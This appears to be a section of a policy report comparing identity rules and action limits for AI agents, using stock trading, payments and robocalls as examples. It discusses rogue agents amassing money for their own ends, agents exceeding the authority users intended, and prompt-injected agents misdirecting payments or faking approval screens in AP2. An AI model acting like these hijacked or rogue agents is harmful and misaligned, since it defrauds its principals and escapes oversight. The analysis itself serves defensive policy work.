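| Credit | $50,000 in total | Passes, for a total of $45,000 | Fails, since the total would be $225,000 | Fails from the second order, which would bring the total to $65,000 |
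| Size | 1,000 shares per order | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Price | Within 5% of the last trade, also at $50 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duplicates | One identical order every ten seconds | Passes | Passes | Fails from the second order |

The broker's checks would give the same results if the owner had typed the orders by hand. But the broker must know which orders belong to which customer to add up each customer's credit total, and it must restrict access to people and accounts it has approved. The market access rule therefore includes a small identity requirement, which covers only the broker's own customers. A customer with accounts at five brokers gets five separate credit limits.

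These checks protect the broker and the market much more than they protect the wholesaler. The agent could stay within the limits on every trade and still lose the whole $50,000 in a hundred foolish trades.

The exchange applies its own controls next. For shares in most large American companies, a price band forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes, though the band is wider near the end of the day. If the average is $50, the shares can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. All US stock trading also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless it is already late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

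A price band or a trading halt applies to everyone, including an investor who urgently needs to sell and has done nothing wrong. A kill switch is more selective because it cancels one firm's open orders and can block new ones from that firm. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

### Knight Capital

In August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight was a registered broker and a FINRA member, and accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

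Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and no one checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so the eighth server ran the old function when orders arrived with that setting.

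The old function was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count, and it never retested the rest of the function. The server kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones. It made four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

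Better identification wouldn't have prevented the Knight incident. The orders came from a known firm, and an algorithm identifier would have led investigators to the right program. FINRA's exam requirement, which came four years later, probably wouldn't have applied to the technician, because it exempts staff who only install algorithms.

Knight needed a check at the last step before the market. It had several controls on orders entering the program, but it didn't compare those orders with the ones coming out. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have reached $2 million in about a second.

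Knight relied instead on people watching a screen, which didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction too.

The market access rule, an action rule, had already applied to Knight for more than a year, though the case is often used to argue for such rules. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. It hadn't considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned. A rule that lets a firm design its own checks depends heavily on which failures the firm anticipates.

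Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of the $460 million the fault had already cost the firm. If the risk of such a loss didn't make Knight check the eighth server, the risk of a larger fine might not have either. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

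On 6 May 2010, in the crash that led to the audit trail, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, emphasized the role of one mutual fund company. Its algorithm had sold $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 index at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price.

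An automatic control on the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures soon began to recover. The pause worked although nobody yet knew who had caused the fall. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling, and some traded for as little as a cent.

Almost five years later, the CFTC accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. According to its complaint, Sarao had modified an off-the-shelf trading program so that it placed four to six large sell orders at once, each at a slightly different price. As the market moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at least three or four price steps away from the best offer. Other traders could see what looked like heavy selling, but they were unlikely to trade with it. Sarao profited from the price changes and cancelled nearly all the orders, a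 practice called spoofing.

The checks in the table would have found little wrong with any of these orders. They were big, which is legal, and their prices were a fraction of 1% away from the market. Cancelling orders is also legal, and fast traders do it constantly. Spoofing is illegal because the trader intends to cancel from the start, and a single cancelled order is almost no evidence of that intent. The CFTC's evidence was that the same trader had used the same program on more than 400 days, while trading in a way that profited from its effects. Investigators had to connect the orders to Sarao to see that pattern.

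Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in the CFTC's case. People still disagree about how much the spoofing contributed to the crash. The CFTC alleged that the program put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market for over two hours on the day of the crash, but the mutual fund's much larger sale was genuine.

Knowing who placed the orders was necessary in this case, but far from enough. By the day of the crash, the exchange knew which orders were Sarao's and had already questioned some of his trading, yet he went on spoofing until 2015. An exchange could have acted sooner by tracking how often each account placed and cancelled large orders. This would check actions, but would work only if the orders stayed linked to one account. If Sarao had spread them over several brokers under different names, the exchange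 would have needed to know who was behind each account. The Consolidated Audit Trail wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't cover futures.

### Regulation AT

In November 2015, seven months after it charged Sarao, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which combined both kinds of rule. It would have required the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check algorithmic orders. It would also have required firms to register with the CFTC if they traded futures by algorithm for their own profit through a direct electronic connection to an exchange. The firms covered would have had to keep their source code where CFTC and Justice Department staff could inspect it without a subpoena.

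The source code proposal was the most contentious. A trading firm's code is often its most valuable secret, and firms feared that hackers would steal it from the government or that departing officials would take what they had learned to a competitor. They also argued that the proposal would have removed the chance to object in court that a subpoena gives the code's owner. Other objections concerned cost and the overlap of the three layers of checks with controls that firms and exchanges already had.

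A year later, the CFTC proposed a narrower version of Regulation AT. It would have applied only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, dropped one layer of checks, and let staff see source code only with a subpoena or special approval from the commissioners. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had opposed the code provisions, became head of the agency in 2017, and the CFTC formally withdrew the proposal in June 2020.

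The CFTC adopted three much shorter principles that December. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must run their own checks on all electronic orders before a trade, and they must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Since the principles cover every electronic order, exchanges don't have to decide whether an algorithm sent it.

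The registration and code requirements disappeared, while looser order checks remained. This shows which measures the industry and commissioners could accept, but it is weak evidence of which would have worked. The principles also give exchanges broad discretion over what counts as a reasonable check, and Knight had used similar discretion badly.

Access to source code would also be less useful for AI agents than for the algorithms of 2015. An investigator could read an older program and find the line that sent the wrong order, but the code that runs a language model shows very little about why it bought 400 shares. A record of the agent's instructions, the information it received and the actions it took would probably be more helpful, and would expose less of the developer's work.

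### AI agents with brokerage accounts

On 27 May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists similar products from Public, SoFi and Coinbase, all launched since March. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and says it doesn't control, supervise or audit them.

That position worried a group of House Democrats. In a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues asked about brokers' duties and AI developers' accountability. They also asked whether existing securities law is sufficient or Congress needs to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). The Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) adds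 that they asked about the legal responsibilities of the agents themselves.

The market access rule already requires a broker to check an agent's order before it reaches an exchange, whatever Robinhood calls the agent. It is harder to say who pays when an agent stays within every limit and still makes trades that its principal never wanted. FINRA raised this risk in its annual oversight report of December 2025, warning brokers that agents might exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their chains of decisions could be hard to trace afterwards.

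Registration has a different problem, because software can combine jobs that the law assigns to different kinds of firm. *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* gives the example of a blockchain program that executes a trade, manages the collateral and settles the transaction, often within seconds. US law has separate categories for brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies, and such a program doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The price band still applies to a trade on a stock exchange even if the software behind it has no clear legal category.

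India's regulator is preparing guidelines specifically for AI. In October its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said they would include accountability standards, kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). In mid-November, IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026) reported that the guidelines were due "soon" and that Pandey wanted humans to supervise critical decisions. The effect of that supervision will depend largely on which decisions count as critical, because NIST's warning about unread approval requests applies to trades too.

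Foster and Sherman also raised the possibility in their letter that many agents trained on similar data will make the same trade at once. Each order could be small, honest and within its broker's limits, so no broker would have a reason to refuse it. If the trades drove prices down, a trading halt could interrupt the fall. But to find out whether one model was behind it, regulators would need the model to have the same identifier at every firm. The audit trail identifies customers rather than models, and Europe's codes differ from firm to firm.

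## Payments: customer checks and transaction limits

A US bank must check a customer's identity around the time it opens an account, then monitor the account for as long as it stays open. Lawmakers wrote neither requirement with AI agents in mind. Under these requirements, the wholesaler's agent can take payments and send refunds today even though the wholesaler's bank may have no record of the agent.

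### Before the account opens

The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the government's online text of the rule, requires the bank to first obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. The identification number is a taxpayer number for Americans, but foreigners can give a passport number instead.

The bank must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can finish within a reasonable time after the account opens. The wholesaler might show its articles of incorporation, or the bank might compare the wholesaler's details with a public database. The bank must also check the customer against federal lists of known or suspected terrorists and keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

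An AI agent can't become a customer because it has no date of birth, taxpayer number or legal personality, so it has to use the account of a person or firm. The rule requires few checks on who operates the account afterwards. The bank has to identify the people with authority over a company's account only if it can't verify the company in other ways. The wholesaler can therefore connect an agent, replace it or run twenty copies of it without triggering a new identity check, although the bank's own terms may forbid sharing a password.

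Company law could change this. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law to let agents run companies, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. Such a company could have articles of incorporation, an address and a taxpayer number, so a bank could probably open an account for it using the usual form. The bank would still not know which agent was spending the company's money.

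### While the account is open

FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime unit) and other agencies have warned banks that identifying customers properly doesn't satisfy their duties to report suspicious activity and obey sanctions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018) also requires continuous monitoring of accounts for suspicious transactions.

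Software flags unusual patterns, such as a run of payments just below a limit, and an analyst reviews the alerts. US banks generally have to report suspicious transactions that add up to $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days, and aren't allowed to tell the customer. Together, the forty stolen refunds would qualify. But reporting them to the government doesn't stop the payments, so unless the bank's own fraud department stepped in, the thief would have the money weeks before any investigator read the report.

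Sanctions screening, by contrast, can stop a payment. The bank compares the parties' names with government lists and must block or reject the payment if a match is genuine. This check happens at the point of effect, but it still tests identity. It would catch none of the forty refunds unless the thief was on a list, and it can delay an honest customer who shares a name with someone on a list.

Spending limits are much simpler, and banks and their customers usually set them by contract. A daily cap of $2,000 on refunds would limit the thief to four of the forty on the first day.

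### Approval for one amount and one payee

EU law goes further. Under the second Payment Services Directive, people who pay online must usually prove who they are in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Their approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows the payer both and creates a code that becomes invalid if either changes.

This rule combines the two approaches, since it establishes that the account holder approved and limits what the approval covers. It would help against the hidden instruction that made the wholesaler's agent send $490 to a stranger, because an unfamiliar name would appear on the owner's phone before any money left, although the owner would still have to read it.

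A bank can skip the extra check for online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last full check total €100 or number five, depending on which limit the bank uses. Regulators evidently expected thieves to split large payments into small ones. The bank can also skip the check for payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for businesses that use dedicated payment systems the authorities consider secure enough. For a batch of payments, one approval can cover the total and all the named payees.

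An agent that shops alone fits this rule badly. If the owner says "buy a label printer when one costs less than €200", there is a maximum price but no exact amount, and perhaps no single shop. The purchase would have to fall under an exception, or the owner would have to approve the final order.

### One purchase under AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules for purchases by agents. It is built around signed statements called mandates. The shop checks a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The firms that handle the payment receive a payment mandate, which covers the money.

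If the user is present, they approve the exact order, much as the EU rule requires. If they will be away, they first sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. For example, before boarding a long flight, the wholesaler's owner could sign open mandates for a label printer costing at most $200 from either of two shops.

| Step | What it establishes about identity | How it limits the act |
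|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the task back and drafts the open mandates | Nothing yet | Lists the acceptable printers, the two shops, the card and the $200 maximum |
| The owner reads the limits on a trusted screen and approves them with a fingerprint | The owner agreed, and this agent's key may use the mandates | The mandates can expire after a short time |
| The agent finds a printer for $180, and the shop signs the order | Which shop is selling | Fixes the item and the price |
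| The agent signs closed mandates for that order | The signer holds the agent's key | Ties the payment to this order |
| The firm that supplies the card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token | Both signatures are valid | Refuses a wrong amount, shop or card |
| The shop checks the checkout mandates | Both signatures are valid | Refuses goods the owner didn't allow |
| The shop's payment processor checks the token, and the card's issuer approves or declines | Whose account will pay, which the issuer knows from its own customer checks | The issuer can refuse or demand the owner's confirmation |

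The shop and the payment processor then send signed receipts. The banks settle the payment through the ordinary card system, usually a day or two later.

If the agent controlled the trusted screen, a hijacked agent could show the owner a $200 limit and sign one for $2,000. AP2 therefore requires ordinary software, with no language model, to run the screen and check every mandate. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacker could still make the agent buy the worse of two acceptable printers, but a payment to a stranger's account would fail.

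The protections against repeat purchases are weaker. The agent must not use one open mandate for several orders at once, but a hijacked agent might do so anyway. The specification allows payment firms to reject the extra orders but does not require them to. If they don't keep track of the orders, the owner could end up with three printers and a $540 bill. For mandates that allow repeat purchases, AP2 includes a budget limit, and whoever checks it must keep a running total.

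In one version of AP2, the agent provider signs on the user's behalf, and the other firms accept the signature if the provider is on a list they trust. That list is in effect a private register of agent providers. AP2 doesn't cover transfers of authority between agents. Its records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't determine who pays.

AP2 is still at an early stage. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added purchases with no human present. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, now oversees the protocol. The alliance announced two working groups on agents on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land, and Mastercard contributed a related system for recording what users have authorised. The first version of AP2 was designed mainly for cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so it wouldn't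 yet cover the wholesaler's refunds by bank transfer. By 28 July, Lumar (2026), a software company that tracks such standards, had found pilots but no verified outside firm using AP2 in normal business, so there is little evidence yet of how much fraud it prevents.

### How much criminal money do banks stop?

There is much more evidence on the older controls, and most of it is discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze probably 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. Europol's 2016 report *Does crime still pay?* estimated that EU authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%.

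Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in a 2020 paper that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

The main dispute is over the total amount laundered, because criminals hide it. If they laundered half as much as the UN office estimated, the interception rate would be twice as high, even though banks' checks were no better. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody can properly evaluate the system without better data. Confiscation is also an incomplete measure of success. It misses crimes that people didn't commit because they couldn't safely use the money, and it includes money that police found without a bank's help.

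Costs are easier to measure. The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven banks in 2020 and found that compliance had cost each bank between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. The cost was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

Monitoring also produces many false alarms. In 2017, 19 institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations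 between 2015 and 2018.

Some companies that are expected to check their customers also have a strong financial reason not to. Fortune (2026) reports that when the cryptocurrency exchange Binance settled with the US government in 2023, prosecutors said it had put profit ahead of compliance and facilitated billions of dollars in illegal transactions involving users in countries such as Iran, Cuba and Syria.

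These results are a poor guide to how well simple limits on agents would work. Launderers try to make criminal payments look ordinary, so a bank has to guess at their purpose, but it can check directly whether a refund exceeds $500 or goes to an account on an approved list. The results are more relevant to proposals that rely on banks to spot suspicious agents, and they suggest that an agent ID alone wouldn't make that easy.

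### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. Binance's first report, as described in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), traced the theft to June, when an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. In September, a fake job interview led a second engineer to download malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

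People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) emphasises that the first employee had been trying to install an AI coding tool. But Binance noticed that problem and replaced the computer, and the attackers kept only information about the wallet team. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considers the internal AI tool the only real novelty, and told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that none of the other steps needed an AI model.

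The attackers, not the tool, sent the money nine days later from a developer's computer, using a malicious script and stolen credentials. But the tool was part of their route, and it belonged to Binance, which presumably knew what it was and had chosen to connect it. Entering it in a public register wouldn't have changed that. The bank-style customer checks were also irrelevant, because the thieves weren't acting as customers.

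The day before Binance's report was published, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argued in the column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that a genuine login doesn't make the work done under it legitimate. 이 recommends separating permission to read from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. For example, an AI tool that summarises documents doesn't need permission to send them to outside addresses.

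Binance had controls on withdrawals, but the transfers bypassed its usual withdrawal process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. Binance then suspended withdrawals, but this couldn't stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures to cancel the attackers' permissions. The last theft came almost four hours after the first. Knight Capital's limits had failed for a similar reason, because they weren't connected to the last step before orders reached the market. An hourly cap on transfers out of the wallets might have saved most of the money, but only if the attackers couldn't bypass or disable it.

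After the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block transactions connected with them (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A firm can follow such a list without knowing who controls an address, but it has to keep up with the funds as they move. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, described thousands of apparently automated transactions that moved and exchanged the stolen funds within days.

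### Should agents have access to money at all?

AP2 and similar protocols make it easier to see what an agent was authorised to buy, but Hadfield and colleagues point out that the protocols do nothing to stop an agent from growing rich. Someone could tell an agent to gather as much financial power as possible, and it might succeed before regulators noticed. A future agent might also do this for its own purposes.

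Hadfield and colleagues suggest three ways to restrict agents' access to payment systems. Agents might have to pass compliance checks before paying anyone, the law might limit the kinds of transaction they can make, and banks might freeze accounts linked to rogue agents. The compliance checks are an identity rule, while the transaction limits depend on both the agent and the act. A freeze would need evidence about both, because the account would normally be in a human's or a company's name.

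Strict limits would be unpopular. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of consumers would let AI do all their shopping for at least one type of product. They raise the larger objection themselves, which is that agents would move to cryptocurrency, which has no real barrier to entry and no built-in identity check. A rogue agent could do informal work online and keep its earnings in a hidden wallet. Customer checks throughout the economy might prevent this, but Hadfield and colleagues think such checks would be onerous and hard to apply evenly.

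The Binance theft supports this objection only in part. By early November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of the stolen assets, had been frozen or blocked. That is far more than the 0.2% or 2.2% estimated for criminal money in general, so cryptocurrency can sometimes be frozen. But this was perhaps the largest theft in history, and the FBI was sharing the addresses. An agent quietly earning $300 a week would not attract that kind of attention.

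The objection is strongest against a complete ban. If an agent could spend $500 a week through its principal's bank account, with a fixed list of payees, most honest principals would have little reason to move to cryptocurrency. The bank would also see the payments. A dishonest principal could still switch to cryptocurrency, but would have to convert it into ordinary money whenever a landlord or supplier refused to take it. Exchanges that do this often have to check their customers' identities, which gives regulators another place to intervene.

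## Telephone calls: caller authentication and call blocking

For nearly every call they put onto a modern network, American phone carriers must tell the receiving carrier how sure they are of the caller's identity. Banks also check who their customers are, but they don't usually share how sure they are with the receiving bank. Thousands of carriers have joined the phone system's scheme since 2021, and one software vendor publishes monthly figures on the results. This makes it the best-documented large test of identifying automated actors, although Congress ordered it with recorded messages in mind rather than AI agents.

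A robocall plays a recorded or artificial voice, and software usually dials the number. Many robocalls are legal, such as a school's snow-closure announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) puts the US total at 4.2 billion in April 2026, or about 13 per person. Scammers often fake the number on the recipient's screen, known as spoofing, so that the call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour. In 2019 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, to make carriers authenticate callers' numbers.

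### How a carrier signs a call

The system, STIR/SHAKEN, is named after the acronyms of two technical standards. It uses digital signatures, as an agent's credential does, but the carrier, rather than the caller, holds the private key. The FCC's May 2026 proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, describes the steps.

A carrier needs permission before it can sign calls. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions, and its administrator gives each qualifying carrier a token. The carrier presents the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities and receives a certificate, which ties the carrier's name to its public key. Certificates expire, so the carrier needs a valid token each time it renews.

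Suppose the wholesaler's agent calls a café. The carrier that puts the call onto the network writes a short statement containing the caller's number, the café's number and the time. It adds a grade of A, B or C, called an attestation, for how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to the number. It signs the statement and sends it with the call, along with a link to its certificate. The café's carrier uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the number on the way. Since the statement covers only this call, a scammer can't copy it onto a different one.

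The café's carrier decides how to use the result. It might show a tick beside the number or feed the grade into its software for labelling and blocking suspicious calls.

The last column of this table comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software to hundreds of carriers and reports on the calls they receive.

| Attestation | What the carrier asserts | How the wholesaler's agent might get it | Share that were robocalls, August 2026 |
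|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | It calls through the carrier that issued the wholesaler's number | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number | It calls through another carrier but shows the wholesaler's main number, which is legal | 3.8% |
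| C | It can't vouch for the caller | It calls from abroad, through a carrier that brings foreign calls into the US | 7.8% |

The wholesaler might not be the carrier's customer, because an agent provider could buy phone service in bulk, perhaps through a chain of resellers, and include it in the subscription. The carrier would then know the provider or a reseller but not the wholesaler. None of the three grades shows whether a person or a machine is speaking.

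### A register that other carriers must check

The FCC also keeps a register of carriers, the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it opened in 2021. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), every carrier must now file its business details, state whether it signs calls, and describe how it keeps illegal calls off its network. The public can read the filings. A carrier may accept calls directly from another carrier only if that carrier's filing is in the database.

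If the FCC removes a carrier's filing from its database, other carriers stop accepting that carrier's calls. This is very close to the off-switch that Hadfield wants for AI agents. Such a system is easier to run for carriers than for AI agents because carriers deal with one another constantly and can check the database automatically.

In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers with deficient filings from its Robocall Mitigation Database, and the rest of the industry had two business days to stop taking their calls. The FCC had first warned roughly 2,400 carriers in December 2024, more than eight months earlier. Carriers can check a revocation list quickly, but a regulator needs much longer to decide fairly who belongs on it.

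The register is also easy to enter. By July 2026 it again held more than 11,000 filings. The FCC is looking into whether some people create dummy filings in advance so that a dishonest carrier can start sending calls quickly.

### What the signatures achieved

In August 2026, five years after the first deadline, only 54.8% of the calls that reached TransNexus's customers still carried a signature. This was the highest share the company had recorded. Some calls lose their signatures because they cross older parts of the phone network that can't transmit them. TransNexus's customers aren't a random sample of carriers, so the national figure could be quite different.

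A call graded C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A. But 92% of C calls weren't robocalls, so a carrier that blocked every C call would mostly block ordinary calls. A grades are also so much more common that they accounted for about two-fifths of signed robocalls, by my calculation from TransNexus's figures.

The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls. The FCC quotes filings with similar findings. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services found that in the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave one to 57%. The A grades on these calls were wrong, because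 nobody can have a verified right to use an invalid number.

It's harder to say whether people get fewer unwanted calls. The 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026 match the monthly average for 2021, when the system started, but that count includes legal robocalls. The Federal Trade Commission, however, reported in 2024 that complaints about unwanted telemarketing calls had fallen by more than half since 2021.

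The best academic evidence comes from *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, by Sathvik Prasad, Aleksandr Nahapetyan and Bradley Reaves of North Carolina State University. They compared complaints, enforcement records and about three million calls, many of them to phone lines set up as bait. They found that unsolicited calls were slowly declining but that robocallers had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN.

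If so, something other than the signatures probably explains much of the decline. Cutting off carriers may be one cause. In July 2022 the FCC told all US carriers to stop carrying a car-warranty scam's calls from eight named companies, and it later reported that these calls had fallen by 99%.

### Why a valid signature didn't mean a lawful call

An A attestation covers the caller's right to use a number, not what the caller plans to say. A scammer can therefore set up a company, rent a number in its name and correctly receive an A for fraudulent calls.

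The incorrect grades have a different cause. Each carrier grades its own customers, and it earns more when they make more calls. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls displayed a number that belonged to a former party official. The carrier Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 of these calls. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that it had a right to use the numbers. The signatures were valid because Lingo had signed the calls.

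The Governance Authority can penalize this by revoking a carrier's token, without which the carrier can't renew its certificate. But it told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except when a carrier failed to pay its fees or supply revenue data. It has revoked others after the FCC took action. Some carriers kept signing calls after losing their certificates, according to the industry group that traces illegal calls.

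Even a false A helps investigators somewhat, because the carrier that vouched for the caller has signed it. They can go straight to that carrier instead of starting with the recipient's carrier and asking each company in turn where it got the call. After the calls had reached voters, Lingo paid $1 million to settle its case, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

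### Carriers first, then callers

Most illegal calls may come from a small number of carriers. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC in December 2025 that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined, and 45 carriers for 90%. This is one company's sample, but it suggests that regulators could prevent many illegal calls by focusing on a few dozen carriers.

The FCC's May proposal takes this approach. Carriers already have a general duty to know their upstream providers, the carriers that hand calls to them. The FCC believes that some carriers skip even basic checks because they want the business. Under the proposal, a carrier would have to collect an upstream provider's ownership records, copies of its leaders' identity documents, and an address that isn't a mailbox or a virtual office. It would have to speak to an owner or manager and look for warning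 signs on the provider's website, such as stock photos of supposed employees. It would then have to monitor the provider's calls and drop the provider if it was likely to be a source of illegal ones.

The Governance Authority would have to carry out similar checks before issuing a token. The FCC would also write the A, B and C criteria into its own rules, which would make it easier to punish carriers for false grades.

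The FCC admits that these checks are stricter than the ones it is considering for callers, and its reason is mostly practical. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail phone connections in mid-2024, about 43,000 per carrier. The FCC also expects carriers to take such questions more seriously than a small business that has never heard of the rules would.

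The proposal on callers, the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), came out around the start of May and is more tentative. The FCC uses banks' customer checks as a model and asks whether carriers should collect each new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government ID number and a second phone number. High-volume callers might also have to state the purpose of their calls and the internet address the calls will come from. The firmest part is a base fine of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail to know their customers. At that rate, Lingo would have been fined almost $10 million for its 3,978 calls, ten times what it paid.

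These questions fit the wholesaler's agent poorly. The FCC hasn't defined "high-volume", but 2,000 calls in a week might qualify. If the agent runs in its provider's data centre, thousands of other customers may share its internet address, so the address does little to identify the wholesaler. The FCC is also considering a new identity check when a customer's calling pattern changes. The wholesaler could easily trigger this check by going from 20 calls a day to 400 when it switches on the agent.

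Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The FCC has finished some narrower work on access to phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will need new national security certifications before they can get numbers directly. On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

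Applied to AI agents, the FCC's reasoning would favour checking agent providers over checking every agent or user. The comparison is weaker for people who run agents on their own computers without a provider, though even their agents have to go through a carrier to reach the café's phone.

### Consent to an artificial voice

American law also regulates the call itself. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids using an artificial or prerecorded voice in non-emergency calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls imitating Biden's voice, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

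The wholesaler's agent therefore needs consent from every customer who answers on a mobile. For a sales call, the customer must agree in writing. For a call about an unpaid invoice, the FCC has long held that people who give a creditor their number have agreed to calls about the debt. The consent requirement mostly doesn't cover a restaurant that answers on a business landline, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

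A human clerk could dial the same mobile by hand, read out the same words and need no consent. So the rule isn't quite an action rule in the sense used here, because what it requires depends partly on whether a machine is speaking. One reason for the difference is that a clerk can talk to only one customer at a time, while software can phone thousands at once for very little money. But a rule on call volume would address that more directly and would also cover a call centre with 500 clerks.

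The FCC's 2024 ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing private lawsuits don't have to follow the agency's reading of the Act. Most judges would probably still call synthetic speech an artificial voice, but they might be less willing to accept that a café owner agreed to AI calls by writing a phone number on an order form two years ago.

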